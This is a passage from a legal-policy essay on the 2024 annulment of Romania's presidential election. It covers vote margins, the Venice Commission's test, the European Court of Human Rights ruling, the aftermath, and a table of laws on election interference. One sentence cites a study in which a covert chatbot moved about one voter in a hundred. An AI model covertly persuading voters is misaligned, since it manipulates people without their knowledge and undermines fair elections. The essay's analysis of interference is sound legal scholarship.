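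None of this shows how many votes the campaign moved. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so roughly one in six of his voters would have had to stay at home for him to miss the run-off. A campaign that reached all 9.2 million people who cast valid votes and moved one in a hundred, as Kalla's covert chatbot did, would have moved about 92,000. The actual effect may have been larger, because exposure probably helps a little-known candidate more than an argument helps a familiar policy.

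If the campaign took just 2,740 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, however, it decided who finished second and faced Georgescu. The summaries of the judgment mention no such calculation, but it is the best reason to think the interference could have changed the outcome. The calculation also shows the danger of a low threshold, since almost any irregularity could have reversed a margin that small.

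### The Venice Commission's test

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, for general standards on annulling elections. In its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), the Commission declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case. It held that a court may annul an election only as a last resort, on clearly established facts, and if the irregularities may have affected the outcome. Requiring proof that they did would be too strict, because nobody can count the votes a campaign changed the way they can count lost ballots. A court that acts on its own initiative must show its evidence and explain why the irregularities could have affected the outcome.

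European courts apply the outcome test differently. Austria's constitutional court annulled the 2016 presidential run-off after officials had mishandled postal votes and released early results. There was no evidence that anyone had manipulated the vote, but the court considered it enough that officials had broken rules designed to prevent manipulation. Romania's election law, by contrast, appears to require that irregularities more probably than not affected the result.

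The Venice Commission also warned that success on social media is not an offence by itself, and that judges must decide whether support from third parties broke any rules. It doubted that the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election. It said judges must hear the candidates concerned and must not rely solely on classified intelligence. APADOR-CH, a Romanian human rights group, concluded in *The 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards* that the ruling fell short on several points, including that nobody could appeal against it.

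Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared it inadmissible without deciding whether the annulment was justified. The court explained that the right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president isn't part of one. The Convention's fair hearing rules didn't apply either, because they cover civil rights and criminal charges, and he was asserting a political right.

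### What followed, and whether voters got what they were owed

Election officials barred Georgescu from the new election in March 2025. In May the mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, beat the AUR leader, George Simion, by 53.6 to 46.4 percent. Simion had won 41 percent in the first round, more than the combined 36.8 percent that he and Georgescu had won in November. TikTok evidently hadn't created most of the nationalist vote, although anger at the annulment may have increased it. Georgescu has since faced several criminal cases, and in November 2026 a court moved him to house arrest to await trial for fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Former Romanian presidency frontrunner given house arrest pending trial* (2026).

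That month Dan said that the annulment had not been legally based on Russian interference. Adevărul's *Nicușor Dan revine cu precizări despre anularea alegerilor* quotes him as saying that whether the operator was a state didn't matter for the ruling. He still holds that Russia tried to manipulate the election. But he has been promising a full public report since May 2025, and Știrile ProTV's *De ce întârzie prezentarea raportului despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* lists deadlines that slipped from "as soon as possible" to "a reasonable time". Fakti.bg's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence* reports that the document had not appeared by late November.

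Annulling an election is the right kind of remedy for a wrong to the electorate because it returns the decision to the voters, which a fine on TikTok can't do. In Romania, though, annulment also cancelled more than nine million votes, most of them probably sincere, and Georgescu's supporters could reasonably feel that the court had wronged them. The court owed the electorate an annulment only if the interference had done more damage than cancelling those votes would do.

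A new election was defensible. Letting the run-off go ahead would have left voters little time to weigh the dense notes, which had been public for two days, and could not have restored Ciolacu to the ballot if the campaign had cost him his place. The way the court ordered the new election is harder to defend. It reversed itself within four days, relying mainly on untested intelligence summaries, and gave Georgescu no proper chance to answer them.

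Dan has suggested that undeclared spending was enough to annul the vote. This goes too far, because under that rule one false set of accounts could overturn a landslide. The better argument combines hidden money, a covert network and a margin of 2,740 votes, and it should have been made at a public hearing.

### Who speaks for the public

American standing rules require plaintiffs to show a personal injury, so they exclude harm that exists only in aggregate or affects everyone alike. Some laws do recognise such harm, but someone must then represent the public, and that person may have an interest in the result. When Romania's 2024 presidential election was annulled, the outgoing president had released the evidence, and governing parties whose candidates had lost supported the decision.

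A government can also use the idea of collective injury against its critics. Hungary set up a Sovereignty Protection Office in 2023 to investigate foreign influence on voters. In 2024 it opened investigations into Transparency International's Hungarian branch and Átlátszó, an investigative news site, both of which had received foreign grants. If foreign help voided an election, a hostile state could also cancel a result it disliked by supporting the winner in a way that was easy to detect.

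The risk grows when the remedy is more powerful and the wrong is more vaguely defined. An official who wrongly annuls an election or jails a critic does far more damage than one who wrongly demands a sponsor's name. So the strongest remedies need the strictest proof, presented in public to judges who didn't start the case. The table compares the laws on this basis.

| Law | Recognised victim | What somebody has to prove | Remedy |
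|---|---|---|---|
| US standing rules for federal suits | A person with an injury of her own | A concrete injury, its cause, and that a court can help | Damages or an injunction, but nothing for a grievance shared by all |
| US ban on foreign election spending | The American political community | A foreign citizen's spending for or against a candidate | Fines and prosecution |
| US state laws on AI in campaigns | Usually the imitated candidate, sometimes voters | A deceptive or unlabelled fake, often close to a vote | Injunctions, damages or penalties |
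| British election petition | The voters in that election | Listed offences by the winner's side, or offences widespread enough to have affected the result | A new election |
| British foreign interference offence | The state and its political processes | A link to a foreign power, a prohibited method and, normally, intent | Up to 14 years in prison |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The public, through its debate and elections | Failure to assess or reduce a foreseeable risk | Fines of up to 6 percent of turnover, and orders to change the service |
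| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A person or group | Manipulative technique, distorted decision and significant harm | Removal of the system, and fines of up to 7 percent |
| AI Act, high-risk election systems, from December 2027 | Voters, as holders of fundamental rights | A system meant to influence votes, and a breach of its maker's duties | Correction or withdrawal, and fines of up to 3 percent |
| EU code of practice on general-purpose AI | Large populations | Failure to meet the Act's underlying duties on systemic risk | Fines of up to 3 percent |
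| EU political advertising regulation | Voters, as an audience | A hidden sponsor, unlawful targeting or a banned foreign sponsor | Fines of up to 6 percent |
| Annulment by Romania's Constitutional Court | The electorate | By the Venice Commission's standard, established irregularities that may have affected the outcome | A new election |
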